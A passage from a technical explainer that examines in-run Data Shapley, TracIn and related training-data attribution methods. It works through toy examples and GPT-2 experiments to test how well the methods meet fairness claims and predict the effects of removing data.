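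The method also needs activations and an error for the validation example, so Wang and colleagues add that example to the batch and backpropagate all the losses together. They build the update from the saved activations and errors of the training examples alone, so that the model does not train on its validation data. One backward pass provides both the scores and the update.

Second-order scores need one more pass to calculate the product of the Hessian and the sum of the batch's gradients. This product is the same for every example, so the software has to calculate it only once per step.

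### Where the shortcut came from

The idea behind the ghost dot-product comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record. Private training clips each example's gradient separately, so it needs the length of each one. In 2021, Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer published a way to find these lengths without forming the gradients. Wang and colleagues credit this technique, ghost clipping, as their inspiration. The squared length of a gradient is its dot product with itself. For the training example in the table, it is 5 × 5 = 25, the product of the squared lengths of its activations and error.

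Garima and colleagues had also published the product formula in an appendix to the TracIn paper and noted that it could speed up the method. They used it on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million pictures, but only for the last layer and three checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' contribution was to apply it throughout the network during training and to extend it to sequences and second-order scores. They mention that Sang Keun Choe and colleagues used a similar decomposition in 2024 to speed up influence functions.

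### Speed on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and measured training speed in texts per second. The last column converts these speeds into the time needed for 320,000 texts, or 20,000 steps with batches of 16.

| Method | Texts per second | Time for 320,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Training without scores | 76.2 | 70 minutes |
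| First order, ghost dot-product | 70.5 | 76 minutes |
| Second order, ghost technique | 34.4 | 2.6 hours |
| First order, separate gradients | 4.2 | 21 hours |
| Second order, separate gradients | 1.8 | 49 hours |

The 8% increase for first-order scores is close to what we should expect, since adding one validation text makes a batch of 16 about 6% larger. Scoring against 16 validation texts would double the batch, and training would take roughly twice as long.

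Wang and colleagues say that the ghost techniques are more than 30 times faster than computing separate gradients, but their figures give smaller, though still large, speedups of about 17 times at first order and 19 times at second order. Computing second-order scores more than doubles the training time, which is hard to justify where they barely change the results.

The method adds little extra computation only if the whole batch fits in memory. Otherwise the software must split the batch into smaller parts, which requires more backward passes. The largest model tested was Pythia-410M, with 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work on larger models with enough computing power, but they didn't test this.

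The in-run paper also describes its scores as free of additional approximations. This is true of the dot products, but the plain SGD formula only approximated each text's contribution to the actual updates, because the GPT-2 training used AdamW and gradient clipping.

### Choosing validation examples in advance

In-run scores need the validation gradient at every step, so the developer must supply the validation examples before training begins. Garima and colleagues rejected this requirement because they wanted to explain predictions after training. They noted that an existing technique might help compute the ideal score during a run, but considered it less relevant for this reason. Wang and colleagues write that their approach "completely overcomes" the computational obstacle, but it removes the need to replay the run only for examples that the developer chose before training.

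Saving the parameters from every training step for later use isn't practical. One copy of GPT-2 Small's parameters takes about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter, so saving a copy from each of 20,000 steps would take about 10 terabytes. Garima and colleagues describe how to compress the training gradients with random projections, which preserve dot products on average. But the analyst still needs the parameters from each step to calculate a new example's gradient at that step.

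Developers often know the validation data in advance. Wang and colleagues cite public benchmarks, machine-learning competitions and regulatory requirements as examples. Someone filtering a training set can also use a fixed validation set, as Wang and colleagues did with the Pile.

Dividing a chatbot's revenue among publishers is harder, because the chatbot answers users only after training has finished. A developer could prepare a sample of likely answers beforehand and score the training texts against it, but the results would depend on how well the sample matched what people later asked. Replaying the run would give scores for the real answers, but the developer would have to train the model again and reproduce the original run exactly.

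For validation data that arrives late, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them, as TracInCP does. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can strongly affect the results and that it is unclear which to pick.

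## Do the Shapley fairness properties hold over a whole training run?

Every game has a Shapley value that satisfies the four axioms, so in-run Shapley values satisfy them too. But the axioms are statements about the worths of coalitions. Symmetry, for instance, promises equal credit to two examples that add the same worth to every coalition, and whether this is fair depends on what the worths measure. Three games matter here:

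| Game | Worth of a subset of the training data |
|---|---|
| First-order in-run | Its members' gradient dot products with the validation example, times the learning rate, added up over the steps |
| Exact in-run | The loss drops its members' gradients would cause at each step, starting from the parameters of the real run |
| Retraining | The loss drop of a model trained on the subset alone |

Wang and colleagues write that their approach "adheres to the fairness axioms". This is true for the first two games, but a data owner who hears that the scores are fair may well think the claim is about the third game.

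In the toy examples below, retraining on a subset means starting from the same parameters, keeping the original order, and skipping examples outside the subset.

### What a subset is worth in the in-run game

The summed worth of a subset generally differs from the loss change of a run trained only on that subset, because later steps in the actual run start from parameters that examples outside the subset helped to produce. The in-run game is therefore not the retraining game, although Wang and colleagues interpret the summed worth as the loss change of the entire run in a scenario "where only a subset of the training data S is used". Their interpretation is right for the full training set and the empty set. If the run uses each example once, it is also right for a subset that contains every example up to some step and none after it.

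A three-step run shows how large the error can be. The one-parameter model starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. The validation target is 1, so the validation loss starts at 0.5. Training uses example G (target 1), then H (target 0), then G again.

| Step | Example | $w$ after the step | Validation loss after the step | Loss drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | H | 0.25 | 0.281 | −0.156 |
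| 3 | G | 0.625 | 0.070 | 0.211 |

In the in-run game, G alone is worth 0.375 + 0.211 = 0.586. No training run could lower the loss by that much, because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't fall below zero. Training on G alone would move $w$ to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which lowers the loss by 0.469. G's in-run value includes repairing the damage that H did, but a run on G alone would have no such damage to repair.

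A subset's worth comes from a series of one-step experiments, each starting again from the real run's parameters.

### Two copies at different steps

Suppose a training set consists of two identical records. The loss on each record and the validation loss are both $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, the model starts at $w = 0$, and the learning rate is 0.5. In the earlier example, two such records shared a batch and got equal scores, but here each record is used in a separate step. The first step moves $w$ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75, so the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

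| | First-order in-run | Exact in-run | Retraining-based Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record used first | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.234 |
| Record used second | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Sum | 0.625 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

In both in-run games, the record that came first gets four times as much credit as its copy. This is consistent with the symmetry axiom. In the exact in-run game, the first record adds 0.375 to every coalition and its copy adds 0.094, so the two are not interchangeable players. They are interchangeable in the retraining game, because either record alone would lower the loss by 0.375. With a learning rate of 1, the first record would move $w$ all the way to the target, and its copy would score zero.

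When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, the average scores of texts from every domain moved towards zero over the first 10,000 steps, and they conclude that data used later contributes less. They present capturing this effect of timing as an advantage over retraining-based Data Shapley, which can't do so. The learning rate also makes the scores of copies differ, because every first-order score is proportional to it. It rose during the first 2,000 steps and then ranged between 0.0006 and 0.00006.

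If a developer shuffles the data at random, each of the two records is equally likely to come first. Each record's expected exact score is therefore the average of 0.375 and 0.094, which is 0.234. This equals the retraining-based value, which splits the same total equally between the two identical records. Random order therefore restores symmetry on average over many runs, but not within any single run.

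Using the data more than once doesn't make the two records' totals equal either. After a second pass in the opposite order, the record that came first in the first pass has a total of 0.381 and the other has 0.117, because most of the loss drop happened in the first pass.

Two publishers who supplied the same article could receive very different payments because of how the training data was shuffled, even though their chances were equal before the shuffle. An analyst could average the scores over several runs, but the average would no longer describe the one model that the developer released. Describing that model was the reason for moving away from retraining-based Data Shapley.

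### An example that only makes learning possible

The null player axiom assigns a value of zero to an example that adds nothing to any coalition. An example the run never used is a null player in both in-run games. The disagreement with retraining concerns examples that the run used.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and outputs their product. Both parameters start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the validation loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The first training example has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2$, so it trains only $w_1$. The second training example is identical to the validation example.

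The validation gradient is

$$(w_1 w_2 - 1)\,(w_2,\, w_1)$$

At (0, 0) the gradient of the validation loss is zero in both directions. The first example moves the parameters to (1, 0), where the output is still 0 and the validation loss is still ½. But the gradient there is (0, −1), so the second example can now reduce the loss to zero by moving the parameters to (1, 1).

| | First-order in-run | Exact in-run | Retraining-based Shapley |
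|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| Second example | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Sum | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The second example's gradient is zero at the starting point, so training on it alone would have done nothing. Training on the first alone would not have lowered the loss either. Because the drop requires both examples, retraining-based Shapley divides it equally between them. In the in-run game, the first example is a null player because the second example's step always starts from (1, 0), even in coalitions that leave the first example out.

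Something similar could happen in language models. Wang and colleagues attributed the early benefit of general web pages to the grammar and common knowledge the model learns from them. If this knowledge also helps the model learn from mathematical texts later, that benefit is counted in the mathematical texts' scores. The web pages get credit only for lowering the validation loss at the moment the model trains on them.

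The first-order and exact in-run games can also disagree about which examples are null, as they did for example C in the three-gradient batch.

### Do the scores add up to the loss drop?

Exact in-run values add up to the real loss drop over the run, while first-order values add up only to an approximation of it. For the two identical records, the first-order values add up to 0.625, although the loss started at only 0.5 and fell by 0.469. In the two-parameter model, they add up to twice the real drop.

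Both sums are too high because the validation loss curves upwards along each step. As long as the curvature has the same sign, the errors accumulate over the run. In the run with G and H, the first-order scores for the three steps are 0.5, −0.125 and 0.281. Each differs from the real change by a third or less, but because the changes partly cancel while the errors add up, the sum of the scores is 0.656, 53% more than the real drop of 0.430.

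An analyst who knows the real loss change at each step could rescale that step's scores so that they sum to it. This gives the exact in-run value when the step has one example, but with several examples it corrects only the total. For the three-gradient batch, rescaling gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0, while the exact Shapley values are 0.365, 0.11 and −0.025. The scaling factor also becomes unstable when the predicted change is close to zero.

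Even exact Shapley values add up to the real loss drop only if the game uses the same updates as the run. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW and gradient clipping but computed the scores for plain SGD steps. The full batch's value at each step was the loss change that an SGD step would have caused, but the next step started from the parameters that AdamW had produced. The intermediate losses therefore don't cancel, and the sum may not equal the run's loss drop.

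Wang and colleagues also say that efficiency makes every score a share of the total, which is misleading when some scores are negative. In the run with G and H, the exact scores are 0.586 and −0.156, so G's "share" is 136% of the loss drop. Retraining-based Shapley gives 0.449 and −0.020, which makes H's harm look about an eighth as large. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. A developer who bases payments on such scores must decide whether those texts' owners owe money. If they get nothing instead, the payments to everyone else add up to more than the total and need scaling down.

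### How accurate is the first-order approximation?

For MNIST, Garima and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes at individual training steps, using 100 random test images. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line. They lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches in their MNIST experiments because training sometimes failed to converge and the influence-function scores they were comparing against were noisy. Smaller steps also make a linear approximation more accurate, so the correlation could be lower at ordinary settings.

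In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues measured the relative error for GPT-2, defined as the difference between the predicted and actual change in loss, divided by the actual change. They drew 20 random subsets of a batch, calculated the loss after an update on each subset, removed 20% of the errors as outliers, and averaged the rest. The outliers were mostly cases where the loss hardly changed, which makes the relative error very large.

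| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| 0.0001 | Below 10% | Below 4% |

The relative error rises as the learning rate falls, which is the opposite of what curvature should cause. The first-order error from curvature grows with the square of the learning rate and the loss change grows with the rate itself, so a rate ten times smaller should make the relative error about ten times smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical error, which matters more when the loss change is tiny. The 10% figure is therefore probably a poor measure of the error from curvature. Random subsets also contain only half the batch on average, so the error for the full update, which is the one that matters for efficiency, could be larger.

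The version published at ICLR replaces these figures with a Spearman correlation above 0.94 between the first-order approximation and the actual loss change. Spearman correlation compares only rankings. For the two identical records, the first-order scores are exactly a third too high at both steps, so both kinds of correlation would be perfect even though the total is wrong. High correlations therefore support using the scores to rank examples, but don't show that the scores add up to the loss drop.

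Wang and colleagues also compared the first-order scores with estimates of the exact Shapley values, computed from 1,000 random orders of arrival. At step 3,500 of a GPT-2 run, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the root-mean-square difference was about 0.0003. The rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.79 mentioned earlier come from the same kind of test at higher learning rates.

All of these tests cover single steps. They show that the first-order game approximates the exact in-run game well at ordinary learning rates, but they can't show whether either game agrees with retraining, because each test starts from the parameters of the real run.

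### What linearity allows

According to an overview of the method in the ICLR paper, splitting the run into steps keeps the Shapley properties "through the linearity axiom". This is true of the summed game, but linearity doesn't make the summed game equal to the retraining game.

The difference lies in the dividends, the amounts that a group adds beyond what its smaller groups account for. In the retraining game, the two identical records have a pair dividend of 0.469 − 0.375 − 0.375 = −0.281. In the two-parameter model, the whole ½ is a pair dividend. The in-run games have no pair dividend in either case, because two examples can interact only if they share a batch, and adding more steps can't create an interaction that is absent from every per-step game.

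Linearity also covers weighted sums over validation examples and averages over several runs, but not measures that aren't weighted sums of losses, such as perplexity, a common measure for language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, but taking the exponential of an example's score doesn't give its share of the fall in perplexity. To get that share to first order, we have to multiply each step's score by the perplexity at that step, which gives early steps more weight. If we treat the loss in the two-record example as an average over tokens, the first record's score becomes 5.8 times the second's instead of four times.

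Accuracy is even harder to handle because it stays constant until a prediction changes and then jumps. It therefore has no useful gradient, and a small step usually doesn't change it. The exact in-run game for accuracy is well defined, but the first-order formula can't approximate it.

### Does explaining one model require a fixed trajectory?

Wang and colleagues defend giving identical records different scores on the grounds that they want to explain one particular model. In the run that produced that model, the second copy lowered the loss by less, and equal scores would hide this difference. An example that arrived after the model had already learned its content contributed little to that model, even if it would have contributed more in another run.

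They also point out that it is unclear which learning rate and batch size to use when retraining on a smaller dataset. Developers normally adjust both to the amount of data, so the worth of a subset depends on whether the analyst does the same. The in-run game avoids this choice by using the real run's settings at every step.

This is a good defence of in-run scores as a record of what happened, which may be enough for someone debugging a model. It is weaker if the scores are meant to set fair payment, because the publisher of the second copy had no control over when the developer used that copy.

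We can also explain one model without keeping the parameters fixed, by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the learning rates instead. Each subset then has a single worth, which is the loss drop when the same schedule runs without the missing examples. The full set's worth is the loss drop of the real run. The toy retraining values above use this game. It gives the two records equal credit and also credits the example that made learning possible. It doesn't guarantee equal scores for all copies, because other examples may come between them in the training order.

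*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), by James Zou and the four researchers behind in-run Data Shapley, uses the same idea for removing a single example. Its measure, trajectory-specific leave-one-out, removes an example from the step that used it, continues with the same batches, and compares the final validation losses. The measure goes back to work by Satoshi Hara and colleagues in 2019. Although it is called trajectory-specific, the parameters can leave the original trajectory after the removal.

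For the two identical records, the measure gives 0.094 each, because the final loss would be 0.125 if either one were removed. In the two-parameter model it gives each example ½, so the first example gets credit, but the drop in loss is counted twice. Copies can still get different scores in longer runs. The paper's example is an early text about quantum computing, whose influence shrinks if many similar texts follow it. An in-run score can't reflect this because it is final as soon as the step is over. Influence functions, by contrast, use only the final model, so they can't give identical examples different scores based on when they appeared in training.

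Computing a full Shapley value with a fixed schedule would require a separate training run for every subset, or at least for a large sample of subsets. In-run scores need only the original run because they ignore an example's effects on training after the step that used it.

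## Do the scores predict what happens when data are removed?

The scores often don't predict the effect of removing a single example. TracIn and first-order in-run Shapley measure how much an update lowered the validation loss at the time, but later training can erase that effect or build on it. The scores are more useful for finding large groups of bad data, where errors in the individual scores partly cancel.

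### Following one example to the end of the run

Suppose a run uses example $z$ once, at step $s$, and we reduce its weight in that update by a fraction $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ we have the real run, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the example is gone. The parameters after the step become

$$w_{s+1}(\varepsilon) = w_s - \eta_s \Big[ \sum_{j \in B_s} \nabla \ell(w_s, j) - \varepsilon \nabla \ell(w_s, z) \Big]$$

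The next update then starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradients also differ slightly. Let $\delta_k$ be the rate at which $w_k$ changes with $\varepsilon$. Differentiating each update gives

$$\delta_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(w_s, z), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\, \delta_k$$

Here $H_k$ is the sum of the Hessians of the training losses in batch $k$, whereas the Hessian in the second-order Shapley formula belonged to the validation loss. Multiplying the shift at the end of the run by the final validation gradient gives the estimated rise in validation loss if $z$ is removed:

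$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(w_T, z')^{\top} (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1}) \, \nabla \ell(w_s, z)$$

This is unrolled differentiation, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues applied to attribution in 2019. If a run uses the example several times, we add up the results for each use.

The factors describe how later training changes the shift. In a direction where the training loss has curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the shift by 10% at every step, so only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, about 95% is left after the same number of steps. Where the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than one and the shift grows.

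We can also read the formula from the left, with each factor carrying the final validation gradient back one step. Just after step $s$, the result is the gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters at that point, assuming training continues as before. TracIn instead uses the gradient of the current validation loss at step $s$, as if training were about to stop.

The two identical records from the previous section, used one per step, show the difference. The final validation gradient is −0.25, and the second step halves any shift made by the first. The first record's derivative is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0625, and the second's is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625. Removing either record raises the validation loss by 0.094. Tracing gives the first record four times the second's score, because it counts the first record's early effect in full even though the second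 record would have made up for much of its absence.

The derivative gives the right ratio but underestimates the rise in validation loss by a third. This is because it describes the effect of a small reduction in weight, and the loss gets steeper as the parameters move away from the target. For a 10% reduction, the estimate of 0.00625 is much closer to the actual rise of 0.00656.

Unrolled differentiation can also credit an example that only makes later learning possible. The first example in the previous section's two-parameter model was of this kind. With the learning rate reduced to 0.5, the scores are:

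| | Tracing | Unrolled derivative | Actual cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 | 0.219 | 0.117 |
| Second example | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

The derivative is nearly twice the actual increase in validation loss from removing the first example, while tracing captures none of that increase. At the original learning rate of 1, the derivative fails too, because the run ends exactly at the validation target, where the validation gradient is zero. Both examples therefore score zero, even though removing either one raises the validation loss by ½.

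### Approximating the derivative

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact unrolling had been used only on models with up to 300,000 parameters. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the derivative through a whole run instead of approximating it from a few checkpoints.

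HYDRA, a 2021 method, takes the crudest shortcut and sets every $H_k$ to zero. The result resembles TracIn but uses the final validation gradient at every step. It gives 0.125 and 0.0625 for the two records, so it removes only part of the imbalance. Bae and colleagues tested HYDRA on clothing images and concluded that an accurate Hessian matters for good attribution.

Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. The long product of factors then has a simple form. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the example's average gradient by

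$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This formula connects tracing with influence functions, which use only the final model and multiply by $1/\sigma$. If the gradients really were constant, tracing would multiply every direction by $\eta K$, the sum of the learning rates. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the multipliers are:

| Curvature | Tracing | SOURCE | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
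| 0.001 | 10 | 9.95 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Tracing is accurate in directions where the loss is flat, because later training barely changes an example's effect there. Influence functions are accurate in steep directions, where training has already converged. SOURCE, an unrolled method, handles both cases, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likewise describes unrolled methods as the ones that don't depend on convergence. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as an influence function that uses the same Hessian approximation.

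Data value embedding, the method in the paper on trajectory-specific leave-one-out, stores a vector for each training example. The final validation gradient appears only at the left end of the unrolled formula, so Wang and colleagues compute everything to its right and store the result as the vector. To explain a new prediction, an analyst takes the dot product of that prediction's gradient with each stored vector. Unlike in-run Shapley, this doesn't require choosing validation examples before training.

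They compute the vectors backwards from the last step, approximating the Hessian by products of training gradients. With this approximation, each example's vector is the learning rate times its own gradient, minus a weighted sum of the vectors of later examples. The weights are larger for later examples with similar gradients, which is why the early text about quantum computing lost influence in the previous section's example.

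For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, the vectors took up 171 gigabytes even after compression. The method also treats layers as independent and uses the formula for SGD, although training used AdamW.

After adjusting for the learning rate, Wang and colleagues found that the influence of Pythia's training texts on the final model was high at the very start, fell and stayed low for a long period, and then rose steadily towards the end. In-run scores for GPT-2 had instead moved towards zero as training went on, which suggested that later data contribute less. Late texts may lower the loss only a little when the model sees them, but little training remains to overwrite their effect.

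The researchers used this pattern to decide when to select data. At each step, they drew twice as many texts as they needed and kept those whose gradients were most closely aligned with a validation gradient. Doing this only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. The selection rule is close to TracIn, since it compares gradients at the current step. Comparing gradients can therefore help choose the next batch even if it doesn't predict the final effect of removing each text.

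### Removing one example and retraining

The most direct test is to remove an example, repeat the run with everything else unchanged, and compare the change in loss with the prediction. Wang and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen training images from a tenth of MNIST, keeping the batch order fixed so that any change came from the missing image.

For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between data value embedding and the actual changes was 0.818 when an image was removed from the last epoch only, and 0.682 when it was removed from every epoch. The second case is harder to predict because the missing image can affect many more later updates. In the same kind of test on a simpler network, influence functions had almost no correlation with the actual changes.

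These results support unrolled differentiation, at least for small models. The comparison included only data value embedding and influence functions, so it gives no figure for tracing. We can't infer from the weak results for influence functions that tracing would also do badly, because the two methods make different errors, as the table of multipliers shows.

Removing one example is a much noisier test if the random choices in training also change. One image among tens of thousands has a tiny effect, and a different batch order can easily have a larger effect. Researchers therefore often remove many examples at once.

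### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether attribution scores predict the results of training on random subsets. Bae and colleagues draw 100 subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the examples, often half. They retrain the model on each subset between 5 and 100 times with different random choices and average the results. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' attribution scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

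$$\text{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big( \big\{ \mathbb{E}\,[f(z', w(S_j))] \big\}_{j=1}^{100}, \; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z, z') \big\}_{j=1}^{100} \Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, $w(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on subset $S_j$, and $\tau$ is the attribution score. The function $f$ measures the model's behaviour on $z'$, for example the margin by which it prefers the correct class. The final figure is an average over up to 2,000 examples $z'$.

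Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Adding the scores in each pair gives predictions of 0.5 for AB, 0.4 for AC and 0.1 for BC. If training on these pairs lowers the loss by 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10 respectively, the predicted order of AB and AC is wrong, and the LDS is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

Like the rank correlations in the previous section, the LDS can't show whether scores add up to the total loss drop. It doesn't test their signs either. All the subsets have the same size, so adding 1 to every example's score raises every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A method could therefore get a high LDS and still give harmful examples positive scores.

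Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn and other methods on tasks ranging from regression on small tables to language modelling with GPT-2. Each method used a single training run. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When training had nearly converged, influence functions also tended to do better than TracIn.

The ranking of TracIn and influence functions reversed when training stopped early. The researchers corrupted some target values or labels and trained for only three epochs. TracIn then beat influence functions on both datasets, although SOURCE remained ahead. Influence functions assume the model has converged, and these models had not. A short run also gives later updates less time to erase an example's effect, so ignoring them should hurt TracIn less.

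The LDS of every method dropped sharply when each subset left out only one example. This is consistent with the high correlations for single removals on MNIST, where Wang and colleagues kept the batch order fixed. The LDS instead averages over runs with different random choices, and the noise left in that average may be larger than the effect of removing one example.

In another test, Bae and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test examples and removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for them. They then retrained the model and counted how many of the predictions became wrong. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE made more predictions wrong than removing those chosen by TracIn or the other methods.

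These comparisons used TracInCP, with six checkpoints in most tests and three in the short runs. TracInCP gives identical examples the same score, while first-order in-run scores can differ between copies. The LDS averages over different data orders, so these differences would count as errors. The results are evidence about tracing from checkpoints, and the full sum over all steps could do better or worse.

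### Finding mislabelled images

The best-known evidence for TracIn is its ability to find wrong labels. Garima and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the images to the wrong class that this model considered most likely. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

Ranking the images by each one's TracInCP score for its own loss, from highest to lowest, placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of the ranking. Influence functions and another method, representer points, found less than half after the same share of images, and random inspection would find 20%. Correcting the labels that TracInCP found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found.

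This is a useful way to clean a dataset, but it tests something much simpler than removal. When the training example and the validation example are the same, the dot product is a gradient multiplied by itself:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla \ell(v_i, z) \rVert^2$$

The ranking therefore depends only on the length of each image's gradient at the checkpoints. A mislabelled image tends to have a long gradient because the model keeps giving its label a low probability. The test doesn't measure whether TracIn can identify which training images affected the model's loss on a different image, and checking whether an image's label is wrong doesn't require retraining without that image.

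A later comparison also suggests that methods that predict removals better aren't necessarily better at finding wrong labels. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. The probability of ranking a mislabelled image below a correctly labelled one was 0.667 for data value embedding and 0.654 for influence functions, although only data value embedding had predicted single removals well. The highest probability was 0.760, for KNN-Shapley, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours and doesn't follow the training run.

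### Keeping good data and removing bad data

The same images also served for a test of data selection. Wang and colleagues kept the images with the highest scores, trained a new model on them, and measured its test accuracy. The same group had tested first-order in-run Shapley with this set-up, so the table includes it:

| Share of images kept | Random choice | First-order in-run Shapley | Data value embedding |
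|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| 40% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| 60% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| 80% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

First-order in-run Shapley was about two percentage points better than chance at removing the worst fifth of the images, but no better at choosing the best fifth. A small set needs variety, and adding up individual scores can't show when the model learns the same thing from two good images.

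Data value embedding did better at every size. Wang and colleagues suggest that it keeps the selection varied by giving similar images different scores depending on when they appeared. In-run scores also depend on timing, so this explanation can't fully account for the gap between the two methods. Including the effects of later training may have helped too, but the experiment doesn't isolate that.

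The largest removal experiment with in-run scores used GPT-2. Wang and colleagues trained the model for 20,000 steps on a random subset of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens, and scored each text they used against the Pile's validation set. They then removed the roughly 16% of texts with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest with the same settings. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

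Some of the removed texts were useless, such as long strings of meaningless numbers and many entries from PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, that contained only spaces. Others looked normal, and the researchers suspect that these simply differed from the validation texts. The researchers didn't compare their scores with a simple rule that discards blank or garbled texts, so such a rule might have achieved part of the saving without any attribution.

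Still, a quarter fewer steps is a substantial gain, and it shows that the negative scores identified a group of texts worth replacing. Because the filter removed around 51,000 of the roughly 320,000 texts in the first run, the result doesn't show that any single text's score is accurate.

A large group of texts with negative scores can be harmful on average even if the individual scores are unreliable. Suppose half of all texts lower the final loss by one unit, the other half raise it by one unit, and a score has the right sign 60% of the time. Among 1,000 texts with negative scores, about 600 are harmful and 400 helpful, so removing them lowers the loss by about 200 units. That figure would typically vary by about 30 units by chance.

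The experiment also measured the effect of replacing texts more than the effect of removing them. The second run trained for a fixed number of steps, so other texts took the places of the discarded ones. Wang and colleagues compared how quickly the two models learned, but did not check whether the improvement matched the sum of the negative scores.

### Are removals the right standard when data contain copies?

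Garima and colleagues did not intend TracIn to predict the effect of retraining without an example. They consider removal an inferior standard when the data contain copies or near copies, because deleting one of them is likely to have no effect.

Duplicate data is a strong objection to tests that remove one example at a time, and it also applies to the LDS. If a dataset has ten copies of a text and one copy teaches the model as much as all ten, only a subset that leaves out every copy will show their value. A random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,000 draws, so a benchmark with 100 subsets would probably miss their value. A better test would remove all ten copies at once.

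Tracing can predict the result of that test better than the unrolled derivative. Removing both identical records leaves nothing to train on, so the entire loss drop of 0.469 disappears. The two tracing scores add up to 0.625, but the two derivatives add up to only 0.125, because each is computed with the other record still in the dataset. More generally, TracIn scores approximately add up to the effect of removing all the data, while unrolled derivatives describe the effect of small changes to an otherwise unchanged dataset.

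Most practical removals fall between these two extremes. If a publisher withdraws its whole archive, copies within the archive can no longer replace each other, but similar texts from other publishers can. The archive's traced scores would not account for those substitutes, so they could overstate what the developer would lose.

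## Does the name "Shapley" mislead?

The name is accurate, because each first-order score is the Shapley value of a game that Wang and colleagues define. But it could easily mislead readers, because the scores are not the only fair division of credit, nor are they a faster way to compute the retraining-based Data Shapley of 2019.

### The case for the name

Wang and colleagues disclosed the match with TracIn from the start, in the main text of their 2024 preprint, directly after the first-order theorem. In an appendix to the published version, they add that the match gives a new way to understand TracIn, as an approximation to the exact in-run Shapley value.

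The closed formula also avoids the sampling error of other Shapley estimates. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that estimated Shapley values don't necessarily keep the fairness properties of the true values.

The Shapley framing also covers cases that gradient dot products handle badly. Wang and colleagues suggest extending it to algorithms that learn in steps but don't use gradient descent, such as k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

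For example, suppose a centre at 0 has two training points, at 1 and 3, and the error is the squared distance from the centre to a validation point at 2. With both training points, the centre moves to 2 and the error falls from 4 to 0. With either point alone, the error falls to 1. Each point therefore reduces the error by 3 if added first and by 1 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Leave-one-out gives each point 1. A linear approximation would predict a total drop of 8, twice the real one, because the centre moves so far in one step. Wang and colleagues suggest this extension for future work and haven't tested it.

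### Uniqueness depends on the game

Wang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to use, because no other rule satisfies all four axioms. They say influence functions lack this uniqueness and a clear theoretical foundation.

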